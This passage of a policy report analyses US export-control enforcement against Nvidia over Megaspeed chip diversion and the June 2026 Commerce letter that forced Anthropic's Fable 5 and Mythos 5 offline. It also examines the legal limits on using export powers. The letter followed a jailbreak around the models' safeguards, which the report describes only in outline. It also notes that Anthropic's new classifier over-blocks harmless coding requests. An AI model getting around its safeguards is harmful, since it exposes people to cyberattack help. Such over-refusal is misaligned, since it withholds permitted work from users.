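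How much the listing adds is disputed. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that it would do almost nothing to keep Megaspeed from getting chips made in Taiwan, because Commerce had left out "Footnote 4", a designation that extends the listing to more foreign-made products. According to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, however, a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made, so the gap seems smaller than McGuire suggests and mostly limited to less powerful chips. In any case, a new chip rule that took effect four days before the listing already required licenses for advanced chips sent to non-American companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. It also formally rescinded the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule.

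### What has happened to Nvidia

Nvidia has faced export restrictions on its products, including the 2022 and 2025 license requirements. BIS has not publicly charged it with a violation, fined it or restricted its export privileges over Megaspeed. Prosecutors have subpoenaed the company as a witness who can help them investigate others, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help*. Attorney General Todd Blanche has said the company is not a target.

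Some members of Congress want to go further. In March 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded that Lutnick immediately pause every license for Nvidia chips bound for China, according to CBS News' *Lutnick should have prevented the diversion of sensitive Nvidia AI chips*. In December she proposed using antitrust law to break up the company. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that another senator called for subpoenas to Nvidia's board. The Securities and Exchange Commission is also reportedly investigating whether Nvidia misled investors, according to wallstreet-online's *NVIDIA*. Of these proposals, only Warren's pause would restrict Nvidia's exports, and only those to China.

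Nvidia's shares fell by more than 30 percent in November, when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over his personal conduct, according to Business Today. The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO* reports that they rose by more than 30 percent on November 23, the day the board reinstated him, though Business Today says they had not returned to their level before the scandal. BIS listed Megaspeed the same day, so investors do not seem to have considered the loss of that customer a serious threat. The price changes reflect how much investors valued Huang and are almost no evidence of what a denial order would cost.

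Nvidia has also changed its compliance structure without a settlement. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate Banking Committee that the company had created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence. The board now has a committee on national security and export controls. BIS might have asked for similar changes in a settlement, but without one, Nvidia can reverse them without breaking any agreement.

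### Why there is no denial order

A TDO requires an imminent violation, and Nvidia removed the most obvious source of one when it put Megaspeed on the no-sell list. According to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), McGuire claims that Megaspeed kept buying Nvidia chips afterwards and has asked whether the ban covered Megaspeed's subsidiaries. BIS would have a much better case if Nvidia had knowingly supplied those subsidiaries, but nobody has published evidence that it did.

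A case about the earlier sales would depend largely on what Nvidia knew. Huang testified that he believed the company had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them to China. But he also said he had learned of government investigations into Megaspeed "sometime in 2024", according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. Nvidia kept selling to Megaspeed until June 2025. An investigation does not prove diversion, but deliberately ignoring signs of it can count as knowledge. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Huang of "willful blindness" after questioning him in private. That accusation is close to the legal standard, but BIS has made no such finding.

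The criminal investigation could explain part of the delay. Prosecutors often want regulators to wait so that a civil case does not expose their evidence. RedState, a conservative site, cites New York Times reporting that the Justice Department asked Commerce's agents to pause their work. But the criminal investigation does not explain why Commerce waited so long to list Megaspeed, because Commerce eventually listed it while that investigation was still open. The Wilmington case also shows that BIS can issue a TDO while it is still investigating.

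The criminal investigations may partly result from resistance inside Commerce. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* cites four unnamed people familiar with the department's enforcement arm, who said investigators began sending cases to the FBI because their own leaders had blocked them. One source described 50 or 60 investigations involving Nvidia chips and other companies, and said officials cut them back after repeated meetings with Nvidia executives. Another said Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, and Under Secretary Kessler spoke several times a day. Lutnick's spokesman called the allegations of interference "completely false".

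A second group of former officials gave CBS News a similar account in *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*. They said enforcement officers found suspicious activity at sites in Southeast Asia and directors did nothing about it. All the sources are anonymous, so the two groups may overlap. Bessent said on the record that the Treasury, State and Defense Departments had pressed for months to blacklist Megaspeed and that Commerce controlled the decision.

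None of this proves that Nvidia bought or negotiated protection. Common Dreams' *Warren Puts Trump and Lutnick at Center of 'Huge Corruption Scandal'* (2026) reports that Warren pointed to Nvidia's donations, including $25 million pledged for a White House ballroom. She asked whether they had influenced Commerce but did not show that they had. Fear of a trade war with China is another possible explanation. Hindustan Times' *Howard Lutnick stalled Trump's Nvidia chip crackdown on China despite repeated orders* relays an Axios report that Trump approved action against suspected diversion three times in 2026, while Lutnick and Kessler resisted and Lutnick warned of such a war. Commerce added no one to the Entity List between October 2025 and the Megaspeed listing. It also held off on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and the memory chipmaker CXMT, according to The Korea Times. A wish to protect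 Nvidia would not easily explain such a broad freeze.

Resistance from Commerce's leaders best explains why it took so long to list Megaspeed, though fear of a trade war may have mattered as much as Nvidia's access. The lack of public evidence that Nvidia was about to break the law is enough to explain why BIS has not issued a TDO against it. The reason BIS has not brought a civil case over the earlier sales is less clear. The criminal investigation is a sufficient reason for now, but if the allegations about blocked investigations are true, BIS may also lack evidence because its leaders discouraged agents from collecting it.

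### Can a company be too important to sanction?

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the third quarter of its 2027 fiscal year, which ended in October 2026. No official has publicly cited the company's size as a reason to spare it. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, rejected the idea at the December hearing, telling Huang that he did not care "how indispensable you or others think you are" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). But President Trump acted as if Nvidia's stability were the government's business. He lobbied the board to reinstate Huang and said afterwards that he had "made the deal".

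BIS could probably fine Nvidia despite the company's importance. If BIS proved that $12 billion of sales were violations by Nvidia, the maximum penalty would be $24 billion, or about nineteen days of revenue. That would be by far the largest penalty BIS has imposed, but Nvidia could pay it and keep selling chips.

A full denial order on the standard terms could stop Nvidia from producing new chips for anyone, including the American labs and cloud companies that rely on them. Nvidia designs chips in the United States and has most of them made in Taiwan, and sending a new design to the factory is an export of technology. BIS could avoid stopping production by limiting the order to certain customers or countries, or by suspending it as it did for Applied Materials. A president who wanted to slow AI training across the United States could do more with a broad denial order against Nvidia than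 with one against any single lab. But the order would affect every lab that uses Nvidia's chips at once, and BIS would still need evidence that Nvidia had violated export rules.

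## The June 2026 letter that took two Anthropic models offline

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a license before giving any foreign person access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within five hours the company had disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Commerce had not accused Anthropic of an export violation, nor had it accused Nvidia of one when it restricted the H20. Commerce withdrew the requirement 18 days later, after Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards and made promises about future releases. This is the closest real case to using export law as leverage over a frontier lab, although the letter concerned two finished models, not the training of new ones.

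### The days before the letter

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. The two share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, a program for using its models in cyber defense.

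Anthropic's relations with the government were already poor. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a second dispute over the original Mythos model, which Anthropic had released to selected partners in April. The government approved a list of 111 more organizations for access, but Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 others. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China.

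Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House claimed it had threatened export controls over the episode, while a person close to Anthropic said Anthropic had acted without any such threat. The National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

Then researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with the White House about something else. Officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every lab's frontier models.

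The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or take the models off the market. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that an official told reporters the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Herrera and Nolan's source on the company's side said the government had given no earlier sign that it considered exporting Fable 5 a security threat. Both accounts could be true if the government first asked for a pause on the day of the deadline.

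Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. President Trump had personally authorized the restriction, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Quartz (2026). Bloomberg obtained the letter and quoted it in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, published in The Straits Times. "Until further notice", Anthropic had to apply for a license before exporting, reexporting or transferring the models to any destination, or to any "'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement expressly included deemed exports. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

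### How a ban on foreign users became a shutdown for everyone

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Lutnick had not told the company to cut off Americans, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called a shutdown for all customers the order's "net effect." Both models were offline by 10 p.m. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

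To comply while still serving Americans, Anthropic needed to know each user's immigration status. Location would have been a poor substitute, because someone logging in from Ohio could be a student on a visa. A passport would not have settled the question either, since permanent residents are not foreign persons under the EAR. When a rumor spread that the researcher Andrej Karpathy had lost access to his own company's models, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* explained that he was exempt because he holds a green card.

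Business customers created a further problem because many use Anthropic's models through an API, an interface that lets one program call another, and build them into sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that a company could cause a deemed export if its foreign employees used the models even indirectly. Anthropic might know that a request came from an American bank without knowing which employee had prompted it or where that employee was. BIS can fine a company for an honest mistake, so misjudging a user could have been expensive.

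*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) suggests in passing that the shutdown may also have had a political use for Anthropic. Taking the models away from American users made the order's effects obvious to them. Anthropic's practical explanation is convincing for the first night, when the company had a few hours to sort what it said were hundreds of millions of users. The explanation is less complete for the next two weeks, when the company could perhaps have restored service to American organizations willing to certify their users. Anthropic didn't discuss that option in either of its statements.

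The government therefore took a product off the domestic market with a power that covers only exports and foreign persons. Restricting training would be unlikely to have the same effect on Americans. A lab cannot identify the nationality of millions of customers overnight, but it knows its employees' nationalities and could move foreign staff off a restricted project while the Americans continued.

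### Two accounts of the safeguard bypass

In the letter, Lutnick cited as a reason for the order the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he did not explain which military uses he had in mind. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos.

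Officials who spoke to reporters focused on the "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. One told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, which might take a few weeks. Others blamed Anthropic's attitude. A person familiar with the administration's thinking said the company had initially dismissed Amazon's finding as "not a real issue". A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" for the controls (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

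Anthropic said the bypass was narrow and had revealed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It also said the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release, and a person close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. Anthropic later reported that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. In Amazon's most serious example, Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit one of them, but every other model Anthropic tested could do the same.

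Anthropic's evidence on the bypass is stronger than anything the government has published. The company had an interest in the result and ran the comparison itself, but it named the models, so others can check the claim. It also reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing group, considered both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If so, part of the department had a much higher opinion of Fable 5 than the letter implied. But this evidence doesn't address the suspicion about who had been using Mythos, which may have mattered more to the security agencies than Amazon's finding did.

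Under Secretary Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done that analysis itself, he pointed to CAISI. The call very likely made some difference, since Lutnick sent the letter one day later. Most plausibly, Jassy's call gave officials an occasion for controls that some of them already wanted.

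### From impasse to withdrawal

Negotiations began the next morning or soon after. On Saturday, June 13, Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, held calls with Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, and Sarah Heck, its head of public policy. The same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, publicly attacked the company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But Sacks wrote that weekend that the issue "should be easily resolved". On Monday, Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department.

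By Tuesday those talks had ended without a deal. Officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts think no current AI model can meet that standard. If they are right, Anthropic could have met the demand only by keeping Fable 5 offline.

Both sides had reasons to settle. Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, according to Fortune (2026). In July 2025 Trump had created a program to sell allies complete packages of American AI infrastructure, tools and models, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). The administration was now hurting that program by showing foreign buyers that Washington could remove a leading American model overnight.

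Investors were also uneasy. In Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank warned that a lasting restriction would hurt American technology companies in general. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the order because defenders needed the models too.

Lutnick eased the order in a second letter on June 26 and withdrew it in a third on June 30.

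| | June 12 letter | June 26 letter | June 30 letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | License required for any foreign person | No license for named organizations and their foreign employees | No license required |
| Fable 5 | License required for any foreign person | No change | No license required |
| Anthropic's foreign employees | License required for both models | No license for Mythos 5 | No license required |

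Lutnick wrote in the June 26 letter that the talks had "yielded significant progress" (quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*). He attached a list of approved organizations, which contained more than 100 American companies and government agencies, according to a CNBC report relayed by Mail.ru's *Власти США полностью разблокировали доступ к ИИ-моделям Anthropic*. The exemption included these organizations' foreign employees, so Anthropic only had to know which organization each Mythos 5 user there worked for and no longer had to determine the user's nationality.

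Lutnick could change the list "at any time", and he reserved "the right to reevaluate and adjust the scope of license requirements". For the next four days, the government decided which customers could use Mythos 5, while Fable 5 stayed offline for everyone.

Anthropic restored both models on July 1, although most international Glasswing partners still had to wait for access to Mythos 5. Fable 5 had been unavailable for almost three weeks.

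### What Commerce obtained

Lutnick summarized Anthropic's side of the bargain in the June 30 letter, which The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes. The company had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on "protocols and standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models". Anthropic's own announcement that day is more detailed:

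- **Safeguards.** Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stops the technique Amazon reported in over 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.
- **Access before release.** For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, government evaluators will get early access to the model and its safeguards. Anthropic will assign staff to work with them.
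- **Information.** The company will promptly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and will share its reports on threats before publishing them.
- **Research.** It will set up teams to work on the government's security priorities and provide "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research.
- **Industry standards.** It will help develop a voluntary security standard for all frontier labs. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is also drafting a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is.

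Commerce did not obtain the safeguard that nobody can bypass. Anthropic said again on June 30 that this was probably impossible, and the government lifted the controls anyway. The published terms also did not include a fine, outside audits or new managers, all of which BIS had demanded from ZTE. Anthropic did not promise to stop or slow training, limit the computing power it uses, or avoid building models with particular capabilities.

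It is difficult to tell how much of this Anthropic would have done without the order. The company said its commitments combined new proposals with existing work, and that it had been giving the government models to test before release for nearly two years. When it objected to the letter on June 12, it also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair legal process. A lab that opposed such oversight might have resisted much longer.

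The new classifier is the clearest result of the pressure, because Anthropic built it to block a technique it considered almost harmless. The promise of early access to future models matters more for later disputes, because it lets officials object before a model is on sale, when delaying it is much easier than recalling it. But their objections would come only after Anthropic had largely finished training the model.

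The promises also carry no formal penalty for breach, unlike those in the Seagate and Applied Materials settlements. If Anthropic stopped sharing information, Lutnick's most obvious response would be to send another letter.

### Training, research and foreign employees

Anthropic did not report any interruption to training or internal research in its June 12 statement or June 30 account. It trained the new classifier while the order was in force, so at least some training continued. The letter named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the quoted passages did not require a license to develop a different model in the United States.

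Under the order, the company's foreign employees could not lawfully use either model without a license. The restriction on Mythos 5 lasted two weeks. Anthropic has not published the number of employees affected or described any project the restriction delayed. Engineers who relied on the new models to write or check code might have worked more slowly, but they still had Opus 4.8.

Employees who worked directly with the two models' weights probably faced the most difficulty. As the Harvard Law Review essay acknowledges, an engineer who can inspect the weights is much more likely to be receiving an export than a customer who only types questions. If foreign engineers were still improving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic would have had to reassign that work or get licenses for those engineers.

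In a future order, BIS could use this against training by requiring a license before foreign employees handled the weights of a model still in development. That would not ban training, but it would hurt a lab that depended on those employees. Lutnick gave up this pressure early when he exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos 5 restriction on June 26, four days before he cleared Fable 5 for public use.

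### Why Commerce did not use a temporary denial order

The June 12 letter was an "is informed" letter, the same tool BIS had used to restrict Nvidia's chips in 2022. It created a requirement that Anthropic could then violate. A TDO would have required evidence of an imminent export violation, and Anthropic was not about to commit one, because BIS was not enforcing any license requirement for access to the company's models. Officials complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" a June 2 executive order on AI and cybersecurity, but that order set up a voluntary arrangement, so ignoring it would not have violated export law.

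A TDO on the standard terms would also have been far broader than Lutnick's restrictions, which covered only two products.

Commerce can issue a TDO within hours, as it did against Dresser France, but only once it has the evidence. In the Quicksilver case, it acted more than two years after the first report. To send the Anthropic letter, it needed only a judgment about how others might use the models. Kessler told the House committee that such letters do not require formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which review license applications. The Anthropic letter did not go through interagency review.

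That speed puts the company that receives the letter at a disadvantage. A TDO expires unless BIS renews it, whereas Lutnick's requirement had no end date. He explained how to apply for a license, but he could decide for himself what would be enough to end the requirement.

BIS could also use the two powers in sequence. If Anthropic had knowingly kept foreign users connected after receiving the letter, BIS would have had much stronger grounds for a TDO. This depends on whether access to a hosted model counts as an export, a question raised in a federal lawsuit filed on June 23. Anthropic shut the models down the evening it received the letter, avoiding both the penalties and the grounds for a TDO.

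### OpenAI's staged release and the charge of licensing

On June 26, the day Lutnick eased the restrictions on Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. It had planned to release the model to everyone, but the government asked for a limited preview, and OpenAI gave the government the partners' names. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety testing, but he wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The administration cleared a broad release by July 8.

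OpenAI agreed to a request, and there is no public sign that it received a letter like Anthropic's. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the progressive think tank Center for American Progress, argues that OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic and treated the request accordingly. OpenAI described the preview as part of its ongoing work with the government. It might have agreed anyway, but it had a strong reason not to refuse after watching Anthropic lose its best models two weeks earlier.

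The June 2 executive order says that nothing in it authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework that would let developers give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. The think tank calls the result de facto licensing, because the government decides in secret which standards a model must meet and who may use it first.

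Officials have made that charge easier to believe. Lutnick announced on June 30 that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next lab to come forward. Kessler, the head of BIS, replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's process. If companies that refuse may face export controls, the process is not very voluntary.

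Still, two releases in one month are weak evidence of a permanent system. No published rule requires a lab to get approval, and a company that refused could make BIS defend its authority in court. The charge persuasively describes how the government treated the most capable models from Anthropic and OpenAI that summer, but it applies to releasing models, and both labs had already trained theirs before the government intervened.

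Members of both parties objected to the secrecy. On June 18, four House members asked Lutnick what evidence he had relied on, whether other available models had the same capabilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

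The four members also asked whether Commerce had sent equivalent letters to other frontier labs or intended to. Outsiders have no reliable way to find out, because BIS does not publish these letters. The public learned of the June 12 letter because Anthropic announced it and hundreds of millions of people lost access to a product. If BIS restricted an unreleased model, no customers would lose access, and the lab might prefer to negotiate in private.

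## Legal limits on using export powers to stop something else

Anthropic obeyed the June 2026 letter and negotiated its way out, so no court decided whether Commerce had the power to send it. Commerce has a good legal claim to control a model's weights, a doubtful one to control the use of a model on an American server, and almost none to control training inside the United States. But Congress has made export decisions unusually hard to challenge, so a lab could have the better reading of the law and still lose in court.

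### Is using a hosted model an export?

When a customer in Toronto sends a question to a model in Virginia, the model's weights stay there, and only the question and answer cross the border. Commerce can require a license for this only if it treats access to the model as an export of the model. For foreign persons inside the United States, it has to treat access as a "release" of technology or source code, because only a release can be a deemed export.

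BIS's definition of "release" weakens Commerce's case. According to Harvard Law Review, BIS wrote in a 2016 rule that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that "potential access" is not one because it does not reveal the technology. People who used Fable 5 saw its answers but not its weights, architecture or source code.

In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS also took the position that remote access to cloud software is not an export if the provider does not transfer technology or source code. The law firm Mayer Brown cites these opinions in an article on Mondaq, and they are still on BIS's website. BIS can reverse an advisory opinion, but it would have trouble justifying a fine against a company that had relied on one.

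Commerce's best reply would be that giving a customer access to a model is close to handing it over if the customer can copy much of what the model does by questioning it. This kind of copying is called distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train a rival model. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese labs such as DeepSeek extract its models' capabilities this way.

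The Harvard Law Review essay answers with an analogy to object code, the compiled form of a program. An engineer can sometimes recover source code from object code, with difficulty, yet BIS excludes object code from deemed exports. If the possibility of laborious copying does not make access to object code a release, it is hard to see why it should make access to a model one. The analogy helps only with foreign persons inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is an export. For customers abroad, a lab can object more simply that it did not send the model anywhere. The distillation argument also fits a few very heavy users much better than a programmer who asks for help with a bug, so it would support limits on suspicious accounts more easily than a ban on everyone.

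*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), makes a different argument, based on the model's answers. It starts from the definition of "technology," which covers information necessary to develop or use an item that BIS controls. If a model gave a foreign user working instructions for controlled cyberattack software, the answer could be an export, and the lab would clearly have sent it.

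This is the strongest argument for regulating some hosted use, but it applies to only some answers. A summary of a lease does not help anyone build a controlled item, and the EAR do not cover most information that is already public. Lutnick restricted the two models themselves and did not specify which controlled items their answers might help someone build. Rozenshtein concludes that Commerce would have to defend a total ban as a precaution, by showing that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block the dangerous answers. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the safeguards could do so.

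| What a foreign person receives | Abroad | Inside the United States |
|---|---|---|
| The model's secret weights | An export | Probably a deemed export |
| Object code | An export | Not a deemed export |
| An answer containing technology subject to the EAR | An export | A deemed export |
| Use of a hosted model, with ordinary answers | Probably not an export | Probably not a deemed export |

### The weights rule and the remote access bill

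Rozenshtein considers model weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself. The unenforced AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 contained the first export controls on weights, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026. The rescission presumably removed the control list entry for weights.

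Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review essay both treat that control as already gone in June, but it was still in BIS's published text. Lutnick could therefore have tried to revive it. A revived control would have helped him with foreign engineers who handled the weights, but not with customers, who never received the weights.

Secret weights can still be subject to the EAR even without a list entry, and BIS can still require a license for them by letter. But in November BIS lost its clearest statement that weights are technology. A lab could now argue that weights resemble object code, because a machine runs them and a person can learn little by reading them. If a court agreed, showing the weights to a foreign engineer in San Francisco would not be a deemed export. Commerce would probably win, because the weights contain nearly everything valuable about the model.

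Congress has considered giving BIS explicit power over remote access. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the bill would let BIS license remote access to controlled items and punish violations, as it already does for exports. The Senate has its own version, S. 3519, but the legislation had not become law by mid-November.

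The bill suggests that BIS does not yet have this power. WilmerHale reports that BIS itself urged Congress to pass the bill, apparently because it believed the law needed to change. Commerce could reply that Congress often passes laws to settle a doubt, and that a bill from one chamber does not change the meaning of an existing statute, but that reply would be stronger if BIS had not asked for the bill.

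Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, to the annual defense legislation. The bill would restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centers. Congress still had to pass the defense legislation, and even then the restrictions would not settle whether using a model hosted in Virginia is an export.

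BIS restricted chips in its November rule without waiting for Congress to act. The rule requires a license for advanced chips if the exporter knows they are going to a data center that will give certain companies more than a set amount of computing power. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if a data center starts using them to give these companies that much computing power. BIS treats the new use as a transfer (in-country).

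WilmerHale doubts that BIS has statutory authority for all of this. But BIS did tie the rule to hardware that has left or will leave the United States. If a lab ran its model only on chips in Virginia, BIS would have no such hardware to tie a rule to.

A lab that uses overseas compute is more exposed. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the license requirement also applies when someone uses remote access to train or supply models for the restricted companies. BIS could therefore regulate some training in overseas data centers based on who will receive the model. The rule does not give it the same power over training in the United States.

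### Did the law support a worldwide requirement?

Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is the part of ECRA that allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a license for any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or certain other countries.

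Section 4817 applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with public notice and comment. Commerce does not appear to have completed that process for frontier models, although the section otherwise seems to suit a powerful new model. Congress did expect Commerce to act by letter, since the section lists informing a person that a license is required as an example of an interim control.

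Four House members raised this problem in a June 18 letter, asking whether Commerce had followed the required process and, if not, what allowed the department to skip it (Office of Rep. Liccardo). Their objection is stronger than Commerce's possible answer because the statute puts the identification before the controls. Commerce could argue that an interim control is useless if the department must finish a public consultation before imposing one, but the control can still save time by taking effect before Commerce writes a detailed rule.

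Section 744.22(b) is the better basis because it covers items that are not on the control list and requires no public process. Commerce could also defend applying it worldwide, because a requirement limited to users in China and Russia would have been easy to evade. A Chinese intelligence officer would hide his name and location when opening an account, and Anthropic could not reliably check who its users were.

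Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported ability to help with cyberattacks gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But it calls a requirement covering every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose, "without precedent". The restriction covered the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models when it lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, whose identities the company knew. Commerce exempted those employees from the Mythos 5 restriction after two weeks, which suggests that it could have made the restriction narrower from the start.

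A court would probably tolerate that breadth more readily in a short emergency than in a lasting ban. It would also want to know what evidence Commerce had. The House members asked for the technical evaluations and the names of the agencies and contractors that prepared them. They also asked whether the government had first given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem.

Other laws would not have easily solved the government's problem. The Treasury has used its sanctions powers to restrict cloud services for Russia, but the statute behind those powers protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. BIS could also publish a temporary control for all models above a stated technical threshold, as Mayer Brown suggests. That would give labs fair warning and treat competitors alike, but it would not make hosted access an export. If hosted access isn't an export,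 neither of Lutnick's provisions covers ordinary customers.

### Could a temporary denial order aim at training?

If BIS had no evidence of an imminent export violation, a TDO meant to stop training would fail the test in BIS's regulation. Officials could not meet that test by arguing that labs build models to sell around the world, so training is the first step toward an illegal export. A lab can finish a model and keep it in the United States, or apply for a license before offering it abroad. A possible violation several months and several decisions away is not imminent, even under BIS's loose definition.

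Suppose BIS has emails showing that a lab is about to send secret weights to a restricted buyer, and officials also want the lab to stop training. Commerce would defend a temporary denial order by arguing that its wider motive is irrelevant because the stated ground is true. It would probably succeed, because the order would prevent a real violation and agencies often have more than one reason for enforcing the law.

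Commerce would have more trouble once it asked for something in return for lifting the order. If the lab canceled the shipment and fixed its controls, the original reason for the order would be gone. If BIS renewed it anyway because the lab was still training, it would be using a power meant to prevent illegal exports to punish lawful work. A written demand to stop training would be strong evidence for the lab, so officials would have reason to make the demand informally.

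Courts can reject an agency's official reason for acting if it is false. In 2019 the Supreme Court refused to let the Commerce Department add a citizenship question to the census because it found the department's explanation "contrived". But the challengers in that case relied on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law that lets people ask courts to overturn arbitrary or unlawful agency decisions. Most of the APA doesn't apply to actions under ECRA, so a lab that alleged pretext would need to do so as part of a constitutional claim.

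### Retaliation and the right to respond

Anthropic has already won two such claims against the Pentagon. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that the company permit "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using them for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly defended the refusal. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

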